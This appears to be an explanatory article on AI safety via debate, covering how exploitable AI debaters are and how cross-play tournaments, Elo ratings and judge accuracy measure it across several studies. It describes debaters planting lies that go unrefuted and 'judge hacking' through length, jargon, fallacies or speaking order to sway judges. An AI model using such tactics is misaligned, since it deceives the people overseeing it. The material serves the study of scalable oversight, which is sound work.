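# Cross-play tournaments, Elo ratings and persuasiveness scores as measures of how exploitable AI debaters are

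## What does it mean for an AI debater to be exploitable?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people who check them. Two AI models, called debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which debater made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way of training models, with the debaters learning from the judge's verdicts. The hope is that a debater trained to win will tell the truth, because an opponent can expose a lie more easily than it can discredit a true answer.

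That hope depends on how well the debaters play, since a lie fails only if the opponent finds the flaw and points it out. A debater is exploitable if some opponent could beat it more often than perfect play would allow, and its exploitability is the size of the difference. The idea comes from game theory, where researchers use it to evaluate programs that play poker and similar games. It matters for debate because a debater can beat every opponent its developers test it against and still lose repeatedly to one they never tried.

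### The debate game

In the simplest form of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, rather than a full comparison of the two places, but that line is informative because each side had an incentive to pick its strongest reply.

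Debaters learn by self-play, debating copies of themselves, so the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play two unequal roles. As proposer it solves a mathematics problem, and as critic it argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, which stays fixed during training, judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change which strategies are best.

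### Why honesty should win, and against whom

Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard it as an empirical question whether this holds for a given judge and topic, but they also give a mathematical version for idealised players. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm that can check only simple statements. In a two-step debate Alice makes a statement, Bob replies, and the judge rules. Alice can force a win exactly when

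*there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge rules for Alice.*

Longer debates add more layers of the same kind, so every reply must have a rejoinder that holds up against every further reply, and so on. Their theorem covers all problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. For any such problem, there is a fast judge under which optimal play produces the right answer.

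Their example is a debate about counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until a single number is left, which the judge can test for primality. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

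If she lied, Bob wins, provided he points to the correct half every time. Below a million, that takes about twenty steps. If Bob chooses correctly 95% of the time, he gets all twenty right in only 36% of debates (0.95 to the power of 20), so a carefully placed lie survives in the other 64%. In those debates the judge made no error and the rules were sound, but Bob chose the wrong half at least once. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Bob always chooses correctly.

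The one machine-learning experiment in *AI safety via debate* came fairly close to testing honesty against any liar. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a classifier that was shown nothing else. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. On each image, the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked. Both players searched through 10,000 simulated continuations per move, with direct access to the judge. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, whereas the same classifier identified only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Such a thorough search isn't feasible when each move is a paragraph rather than a pixel.

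Later theory keeps the same demand on the honest side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) asks for an honest strategy that secures a set chance of winning regardless of what the opponent does, and that a debater with limited computing time can actually run. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. (In an equilibrium, neither debater could do better by changing only its own way of playing.)

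None of this describes two particular trained models. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. They construct cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, although cooperating debaters could learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges on optimal play, and they describe how it might cycle. Both debaters might become honest and, with no lies to answer, forget how to expose them. One could then return to lying and win for a while.

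### Win rate, best response and exploitability

A debater's *policy* specifies how likely it is to say each thing it could say, in every situation a debate could reach. The *win rate* w(A, B) is the share of debates between A and B in which the judge sides with A. Where the protocol allows, experimenters run each debate twice with the sides swapped, so that each debater argues each answer and takes each speaking position equally often. Then w(A, B) and w(B, A) add up to one, and any debater wins exactly half its debates against a copy of itself, however badly it plays.

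The *best response* to A is the policy B that maximizes w(B, A). B may win with a trick that any other opponent would see through, so it need not be good at debate in general.

With sides swapped, a perfect debater can guarantee itself one half. It can't guarantee more, because its opponent might be an exact copy. That it can guarantee as much follows from the minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games: the most that one player can secure equals the least to which the other can hold it, and when both players have the same options that amount must be one half. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, obtain the same symmetry by choosing at random who speaks first. So

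**exploitability of A = (highest w(B, A) that any policy B achieves) − 1/2.**

Exploitability ranges from 0 to 0.5. If a debater wins 80% of its debates against every available rival but only 10% against one opponent built to beat it, its exploitability is at least 0.4. The 80% win rate doesn't affect this figure.

A debater with zero exploitability still loses debates. Many experiments assign the answers, so each debater must defend the wrong one half the time. If the truth is an advantage, perfect debaters might win 90% of debates with the correct answer and 10% with the wrong one, an average of one half. Suppose an attacker, an opponent trained or searched for specifically to beat one fixed debater, can push that debater down to 70% on the correct side but no lower than 10% on the wrong side. The average is then 40%, and if no attacker does better, the exploitability is 0.1. Another debater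 might still win 80% on the correct side against its best attacker but never win on the wrong side. Its exploitability is the same, but it defends the truth better, which is what matters for safety, so it is worth reporting results for the two sides separately.

Where the roles are unequal, one half is no longer the right baseline. A proposer who solves problems and a critic who attacks solutions can't trade places within a debate, and perfect play might give the proposer 70% of the verdicts, or 40%. Usually nobody knows which. The remedy is to let each role face its own best response. Write P(p, c) for the share of debates that proposer p wins against critic c. Then

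**two-role gap = (highest P(p′, c) for any proposer p′) − (lowest P(p, c′) for any critic c′).**

Suppose a proposer wins 60% of debates against the critic it trained with. The best possible proposer would win 75% against that critic, and the best possible critic would hold the original proposer to 35%. The gap between those two win rates is 40 points. If a proposer would win 50% when both sides play perfectly, 25 of those points come from the critic's weakness and 15 from the original proposer's. If it would win 70%, 5 come from the critic's and 35 from the proposer's. The total doesn't depend on the win rate under perfect play, but without knowing that rate we can't tell how much each debater contributes to the gap.

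*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a paper on games such as poker, chess and Go, calls this kind of sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. For a debater paired with its own copy in a game with swapped sides, half the gap equals the "minus one half" figure above.

### A weak debater, a weak judge and a bad protocol

A wrong verdict can come from a debater that misses a reply it could have made, from a judge who responds to the wrong things, or from a protocol in which the best play is dishonest. Exploitability measures only the missed replies, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of all three.

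In the primes example, Bob misses replies he could have made. Better training might fix this, and an attacker could find the weakness by placing lies where he tends not to check. Which replies a debater "could have made" depends on which policies are allowed as opponents. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computing. A debater that lets such an argument pass has not missed a reply it could have made. If no opponent with realistic resources could do better, the debater has zero exploitability among realistic opponents, but the judge may still reach the wrong verdict.

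In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found evidence that judges can be swayed. They had AI models debate who committed the crime in short detective stories with known solutions, then rewrote one side's speeches to play on a known bias by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by anchoring the reader on an early claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one of the four techniques. It also used only rewritten debates that had already shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary bad rhetoric. This selection is less of a drawback for measuring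 exploitability, because an attacker would also select speeches for their effect on judges.

If padding sways the judge, a debater that doesn't pad its speeches is slightly exploitable, because an opponent that does can gain a few extra points against it. Mastering every such trick removes this weakness, so reducing exploitability can mean teaching both debaters *judge hacking*, which is winning through features that sway the judge but have no bearing on who is right.

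Debate outcomes can also change with the judge when the debaters stay the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides of every debate and varied the judge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Exploitability is therefore a property of a debater paired with a particular judge, and a figure measured with one judge may not hold for another.

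Kovařík and Carey give the clearest example of a bad protocol, because in it the debaters play perfectly and the judge updates correctly on each fact. The world consists of many switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The question is whether the number of "on" switches among the first K is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0), and a debater may also give an answer in between. Each debater can reveal N switches, and the judge rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate. As long as at least one of the first K switches stays hidden, odd and even remain equally likely and the estimate is one half. If K is greater than N, neither debater can reveal all the relevant switches alone, so a debater who answers "one half" can keep the estimate there by revealing only irrelevant ones. Optimal play is then to answer one half, which is never correct. More training would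 make the debaters better at giving that answer, but the problem would go away if each debater had enough turns to reveal all K switches.

The formal papers treat the judge as part of the rules of the game, so they don't distinguish a bad judge from a bad protocol. The two problems need different fixes, and Buhl and colleagues argue separately for the judge and the protocol in their sketch of a safety case. The safety case also needs evidence that training has come near an equilibrium.

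### A judge who always sides with the last speaker

A debater can have zero exploitability even when the judge's verdicts are no better than chance. Suppose the judge always sides with whoever spoke last, and every pair of debaters meets twice on each question, once in each speaking order. Each debater wins the debate in which it speaks last and loses the other, so w(A, B) is one half for every A and B, whether they are skilled, dishonest or silent. The highest win rate against A is therefore one half, and A's exploitability is zero. If the debaters also argue the correct and incorrect answers equally often in each position, the judge is right half the time.

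Giving the debaters unequal roles doesn't help. If the critic always has the final word, this judge rejects every solution, so the proposer's win rate is zero against every critic and the two-role gap is also zero.

A judge who is only partly like this distorts the measurement in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the judge follows the last speaker in a random 80% of debates and weighs the arguments in the other 20%. Suppose also that the best attacker would beat the debater 90% of the time on the arguments. Before this judge, the attacker wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of debates. Measured exploitability falls from 0.40 to 0.08, although the debater has not improved. A low figure can therefore mean either that the debater is hard to beat or that the judge rarely weighs the arguments.

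Milder forms of the pattern do occur. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that the second debater has an advantage when debaters speak in turn, so Carro and colleagues had both sides write simultaneously. In the digit experiment, when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 81.5% of games if the liar moved first and 67.4% if the honest player did.

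Swapping the speaking order and averaging the results makes the contest fair to the debaters, but it doesn't improve the verdicts, and it hides the effect of order. Kovařík and Carey suggest looking at that effect, because if reversing the order changes the outcome a great deal, the debate is probably far from rewarding the truth. *AI safety via debate* suggests a similar check, asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles. Both checks take little effort, and both would catch a judge who always sides with the last speaker, which exploitability would give a perfect score.

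### What experiments report instead

Nobody can compute the exact best response to a language model. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at about 10 to the power of 170, which is already far too many, and a debater choosing its next paragraph has vastly more options than a Go player choosing a move. Debate experiments mostly report three substitutes. The first and most direct is the win rate from cross-play, a tournament in which different models, or versions of one model saved at different stages of training, debate one another. The second is the Elo rating, which condenses those win rates into one number per debater. The third is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, tracked as the debaters grow more persuasive. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports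 a rise of 4 percentage points after debate training.

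## How do debate experiments turn verdicts into ratings?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to rank AI debaters that several later experiments copied with small changes. A tournament schedule decides which debaters meet, each pair debates the same questions from both sides, and a fitting procedure turns the win rates into Elo ratings. The tournament took place in December 2023, and its strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, is now several generations old. The rankings are therefore out of date, but researchers were still using the method in late 2025.

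Khan and colleagues wanted a measure of skill that doesn't require knowing the right answers, because people supervising a system more capable than themselves wouldn't know them. They chose persuasiveness, meaning how often the judge sides with a debater. They also had a practical reason not to tune their debaters for judge accuracy. Language models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. Conceding reveals the right answer, so it raises judge accuracy even though the debater has played badly, while correctly lowering the debater's win rate.

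### From verdicts to win rates

The debates were about reading comprehension. Both debaters saw a science fiction story of about 5,000 words, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. One answer was correct, and the other was the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

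Each pair of debaters debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The judge also read each transcript twice, with the debaters' positions on the page reversed the second time, because model judges tend to favour an answer based on where it appears. With 291 questions, one match produced 582 debates and 1,164 verdicts.

If all 582 debates were independent, the standard error of a win rate near one half would be about 2 percentage points, so a debater that wins 52% of the debates in a match may be no better than its opponent.

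### Deciding who meets whom

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, made from four language models by using extra computation in two ways. In best-of-N, the model writes N versions of an argument and a scoring model keeps the most convincing one. In critique-and-refinement, a critic model writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful, and the debater revises. Seven of the debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, seven used Claude 2.1, five used GPT-3.5-Turbo and one used Claude 1.3.

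GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and judged the tournament, so a best-of-16 debater had in effect tested 16 drafts on its own judge. The test was not very realistic, though, because the scoring model saw a stock line in which the opponent merely asserts that it is right, instead of the opponent's actual argument.

Twenty debaters form 190 pairs, and a match between every pair would have required about 110,000 debates. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament instead, a format familiar from chess:

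1. List the debaters in order of expected strength, based on smaller earlier tournaments.
2. Pair each debater with the nearest one on the list that it hasn't yet met.
3. Give the winner of each match one point, however narrow the win.
4. Sort the list by points and repeat.

The usual number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of players, rounded up, which is five for a pool of 20. The tournament stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round was not worth running. Each debater played four matches, for a total of 40. No pair met twice, so the matches covered 40 of the 190 possible pairings, or 21%.

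The 40 matches are far from a random sample. Only 52 of the 190 possible pairs consist of two versions of the same language model, but those pairs account for 25 of the matches. Of the 138 pairs with different language models, only 15 met. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo could have met in 35 combinations but met in only two. This schedule is sensible for ranking debaters, since a match with a predictable result reveals little about their order. It can also correct a bad initial ranking. Khan and colleagues had assumed that every version of GPT-4-Turbo would beat every version of Claude 2.1, but Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 started ninth and finished fourth. However, the strongest and weakest language models met very few times, so the rating gap between them is inferred mostly from other matches.

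### Fitting the ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

**predicted w(A, B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))**

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Adding the same amount to every rating changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues assign zero to Claude 2.1 without best-of-N or critiques.

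Elo predicts the results of matches that never took place by adding up rating gaps along a chain of opponents. The published win rates let us test this on trios in which all three pairs met. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 beat its best-of-4 version in 55.6% of verdicts, which corresponds to a gap of 39 points. The best-of-4 version beat a version with two critiques in 58.7%, a gap of 61 points. Best-of-16 should therefore lead the critique version by 100 points and win 64.0% of verdicts, close to the 63.1% it actually won.

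Other trios fit less neatly. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-4 won 57.9% against best-of-2, which in turn won 58.3% against the plain model. Together these predict 65.8% for best-of-4 against the plain model, and the actual figure was 62.1%. No set of ratings can match all three results exactly, so the fit has to compromise. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise

**total error = sum over all matches of (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²**

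A standard numerical search adjusts all the ratings together until the total stops falling. The uncertainty estimates come from repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The fit does not use the points from the Swiss schedule, so a win by half a percentage point barely moves the ratings, even though it earned a full point in the tournament.

They also compared the results with those from TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system. Both systems produced the same rankings, and the correlation between their scores was at least 0.989 for every judge. This agreement suggests the calculations are sound, but it doesn't test the assumption, shared by both systems, that skill lies on a single scale and debaters never beat one another in a circle.

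### What the ratings predict

Khan and colleagues give three of the debaters ratings that combine the verdicts of three model judges: 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Plain Claude 2.1 is set at zero. The formula converts these ratings into expected win rates, which we can compare with the average of the three judges' verdicts for any pair that played each other.

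| Match (favourite first) | Rating gap | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 v Claude 2.1 best-of-4 | 62 | 59% | never met |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 v GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 | 201 | 76% | never met |
| Claude 2.1 best-of-4 v GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 | 139 | 69% | never met |
| Claude 2.1 best-of-4 v plain Claude 2.1 | 79 | 61% | 58% |
| Plain Claude 2.1 v GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 | 60 | 59% | 52% |

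The three debaters with published ratings never debated each other, so the 59%, 76% and 69% in the first three rows are extrapolations from other matches. They may well be about right. In the two rows with results, the implied win rates differ from the actual ones by about 3 and 7 points, and the larger gap is more than sampling error would usually produce. The ratings alone don't show which implied win rates are for pairs that actually debated.

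### Rating the checkpoints of one training run

A round robin, in which every debater meets every other, avoids this problem. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran one to test whether a model improved at debate during training. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on transcripts of earlier debates, then trained it further by self-play. The debaters were checkpoints, copies of this model that they saved at different stages of the final round of training.

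Their rule for winning also differs from the one Khan and colleagues used. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, outputs a confidence in its choice. Each question is debated twice, with the sides swapped, and the debater in whom the judge has the higher average confidence wins the question. Suppose the judge puts 80% on a debater when it defends the right answer and 30% when it defends the wrong one. Each debater wins one verdict, but the first debater wins the question because its average is 55%. Small differences in skill can therefore produce larger win rates here than in Khan and colleagues' tournament, so a 67% win rate doesn't mean the same thing in both papers.

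Arnesen, Rein and Michael fitted Elo ratings to the results and converted each rating into an implied win rate against the average debater in the pool. The first checkpoint, which had only the fine-tuning on transcripts, came out at 31% and the last at 67%. We can work out from these two numbers how the last should do against the first. In Elo's formula, the odds of winning multiply along a chain:

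- The last checkpoint's odds against the average debater are 0.67 / 0.33 = 2.03.
- The first checkpoint's odds are 0.31 / 0.69 = 0.45.
- The last checkpoint's odds against the first are therefore 2.03 / 0.45, or about 4.5 to 1, which is a win rate of 82%.

The paper reports 82.5% but doesn't make clear whether this was counted from debates or calculated from the ratings. If it was calculated from the ratings, its agreement with them would show only that the arithmetic is consistent. The accompanying figure presents head-to-head win rates as the data used to infer the ratings, so a count seems more likely. In that case the ratings fit very well, at least between the highest- and lowest-rated debaters.

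These checkpoints are about as easy to rate as debaters could be, because they differ mainly in how much of the same training they have had. A single scale from less trained to more trained may therefore describe them well.

The same experiment shows that head-to-head matches can help researchers choose between training rewards without making any claim about opponents outside the experiment. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had to decide how to turn the judge's confidence into a reward, so they had models trained with different rewards debate one another. Models trained on the logit and the logarithm of the confidence won 76% and 79% of the time against the starting checkpoint. Both lost narrowly to a model trained on the plain confidence, winning 42% and 41% of the time, so the researchers used the plain confidence as the reward.

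### Fewer debates, more tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the method beyond reading comprehension to tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge has all the text the debaters have. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a sample of 512 cross-play debates. If these were spread evenly over the ten pairs, each pair would have about 51 debates, less than a tenth as many as a match in the earlier tournament.

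With so little data they changed the fit. Instead of squared error, they minimised

**−(sum over all pairs of observed win rate × logarithm of predicted win rate)**

which is the standard way of choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. They found that it coped better with small numbers of games. They also divided rating differences by 500 instead of 400, so a lead of 100 points predicts 61% on their scale and 64% on the scale of Khan and colleagues. Anyone comparing ratings across the two papers would have to rescale them first, and even then the zero points and the opponents would differ.

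Each of these debates consisted only of opening arguments, and neither side saw what the other had written. The ratings therefore measure how well a model presents a case, but not how well it finds flaws in an opponent's. This is a serious omission for measuring exploitability, which concerns the replies a debater fails to make.

The ratings varied more on the reading tasks than on the others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't see the text has to depend on the debaters, whereas a judge with the same information as the debaters can partly work out the answer alone. A narrow spread of ratings may therefore mean that the debaters are similar, or that the judge relied little on them.

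Both teams also fitted a second set of ratings that treats each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the wrong one. The overall rating combines these two skills, while the second set measures them separately. In both experiments, debaters were generally more persuasive when defending the correct answer, which matters for judge accuracy.

### Ratings split by belief

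The two papers from October 2025 use the method for new purposes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, which evolves debate strategies by selecting for persuasiveness, keeps the Swiss schedule almost unchanged. Each debater again meets the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't yet faced, and the same logarithm sets the number of rounds. Each match has four configurations of side and speaking order. The Elo fit weights each outcome by the probability the judge assigned to its verdict, so more confident verdicts count for more.

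In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) split ratings by whether a model believed what it was arguing. They used moral dilemmas and contested questions, which have no answer key. To find out what each model believed, they asked it about every scenario five times and then again in different words. They dropped any scenario on which at least one model gave inconsistent answers when the question was reworded, which left 145 of 300.

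Four models then played a round robin before a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simultaneous debates, every pair argued both positions and the judge read each debate in both orders, for 24 verdicts per scenario. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating at +110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at +12.9, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. When Carro and colleagues separated the debates by whether a model argued for or against its own view, all four models had higher ratings when arguing for their own view.

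Carro and colleagues read this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the simultaneous debates, however, an average of 84.5% of the judge's verdicts within a given scenario went to the same position, regardless of which debater defended it. They conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

A judge's preference for its own opinions does limited harm to the overall ratings. Swapping sides cancels the preference out, as it does with a judge who always sides with the last speaker. The debaters look more alike than they are, but none is favoured. Swapping sides doesn't correct the split ratings in the same way. If the debaters tend to share the judge's opinions, which is plausible for chatbots with similar training, a model arguing for its own view is usually also arguing for the judge's, and it would win more often even if belief had no effect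 on its arguments.

Another result fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same scenario, one for the model's own view and one against it, and asked which was better on several criteria. For all four models, GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though such arguments won fewer debates before a different judge answering a different question.

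### The same debaters before different judges

Having different judges score the same transcripts is the easiest way to see how much a rating depends on the judge. After their tournament, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the 40 matches that GPT-4-Turbo had already judged. The three judges disagreed about the winner in seven matches. Most of these, but not all, were close enough that chance could have decided the winner. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 42% against plain Claude 2.1 when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 53% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

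The same three debaters ranked highest and the same four ranked lowest under all three judges, but the order of the debaters in between varied. GPT-4-Turbo with both best-of-4 and critiques ranked eighth under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, fifth under Claude 2.1 and fourth under GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth, seventh and eighth under the judges in the same order. Khan and colleagues think the likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo had chosen the best-of-N arguments, so they suited its preferences better than those of the other two judges.

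The choice of judge affects the size of the rating gaps as well as the order, and stronger judges generally produce larger gaps. In the most one-sided match, a critique version of Claude 2.1 beat plain GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 70.5% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Taken alone, the first figure implies a gap of 323 rating points and the second a gap of 151.

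Judges reward some things that have little to do with argument. In a separate tournament with six players, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length. Khan and colleagues introduced their strict word limit for this reason. Kenton and colleagues noticed that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and they speculate that judges prefer models from their own family. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of a similar preference when they looked for one among their judges.

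Other evidence suggests that debate training hadn't just taught the model the quirks of one judge. When Arnesen, Rein and Michael replaced their fine-tuned judge with an ordinary GPT-4o, the checkpoints' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For models trained to persuade without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. However, both judges were OpenAI models from the same period and may have shared many quirks.

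Khan and colleagues put the ratings to a harder test by showing human judges the work of the two lower-rated debaters from the table above, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Model judges had put the two 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and the much stronger GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. With human judges, the two got very similar results, and both were clearly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models are persuaded by different things, so a ranking by human verdicts would look different.

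The evidence for this is indirect. The people judged debates between copies of the same model, and consultancies, in which one model argues with no opponent. They never saw Claude 2.1 debate GPT-3.5-Turbo, so nobody knows whether the predicted 69% win rate would have fallen to 50% with human judges. The experiment also used only 32 questions and 519 judgements, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But a gap of 139 points is not small, and it came from three model judges' verdicts on hundreds of questions.

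## Does a judge who does better with stronger debaters show that they are hard to exploit?

Researchers compare each debater's Elo rating with judge accuracy to find out whether more persuasive debaters help the judge reach the right answer. In several experiments, accuracy rose with persuasiveness. This is encouraging for debate as a way of supervising AI, but it is weak evidence that the debaters are hard to exploit, because the experiments mostly measure accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. In those debates, the honest side (the debater arguing for the correct answer) never faces a more skilled opponent.

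### Accuracy in debates between equals

In the best-known experiments, by Khan and colleagues, copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Model judges picked the correct answer in 76% of debates, compared with 54% of consultancies and 48% when they had only the question and the two answers. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap between model judges with and without the story.

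Each debater from the tournament debated a copy of itself on 400 new questions. All three model judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. In consultancy, the judge instead became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

Part of this contrast follows from arithmetic. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right half the time. If the judge agrees with the consultant in a share *w* of consultancies, and *w* is at least one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − *w*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps accuracy below 60%. Debates between copies have no such limit, because one copy wins and the other loses however persuasive they are. The falling line for consultancy therefore makes the rising line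 for debate look more impressive than it is.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that, within a single training run, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between copies of the fully trained model than in debates between copies of the first checkpoint (433 questions, p < 0.000001). They rewarded the debaters only for winning and didn't use the correct answers in training. When they trained consultants to persuade the same judge, its accuracy didn't change detectably.

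Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect across nine tasks. On reading tasks, stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and judges' accuracy also differed little. Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising accuracy. Debate also helped less on these tasks, giving weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone and making the judge less accurate when it was the same model as the debaters.

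An earlier experiment at Anthropic found no clear trend. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 on the same kind of reading task. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling made them more so, but the judge was not noticeably more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge. Its accuracy across the whole set of debaters rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over successive versions, so this gain came from better judging. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time weren't capable enough to show an effect of debater strength.

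### Do judges benefit from evidence or from rebuttals?

The case for debate rests on each side exposing the other's false claims. A rise in accuracy could have a simpler cause, which is that stronger debaters supply more evidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated the two by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
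| Two consultancies, one for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two sets of speeches, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last appear before either side can reply to the other. Even the other two may not come from rebuttals, because the consultants and the debaters had different training. Single-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. The amount of evidence did increase during training, with the final model quoting 96% more words from the story than the first checkpoint.

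Khan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became clearly less accurate after the second. A judge who saw only the debaters' quotations was much more accurate than one who also saw their arguments. On these questions, much of the debaters' prose seems to have helped the wrong side.

With newer models and a different format, rebuttals again made almost no difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and a copy of it, the critic, assess the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five debater and judge pairings tested, adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions,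 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Removing everything after the critic's opening statement left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed in the other two pairings. For example, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancies but only 16–31% of those from debates.

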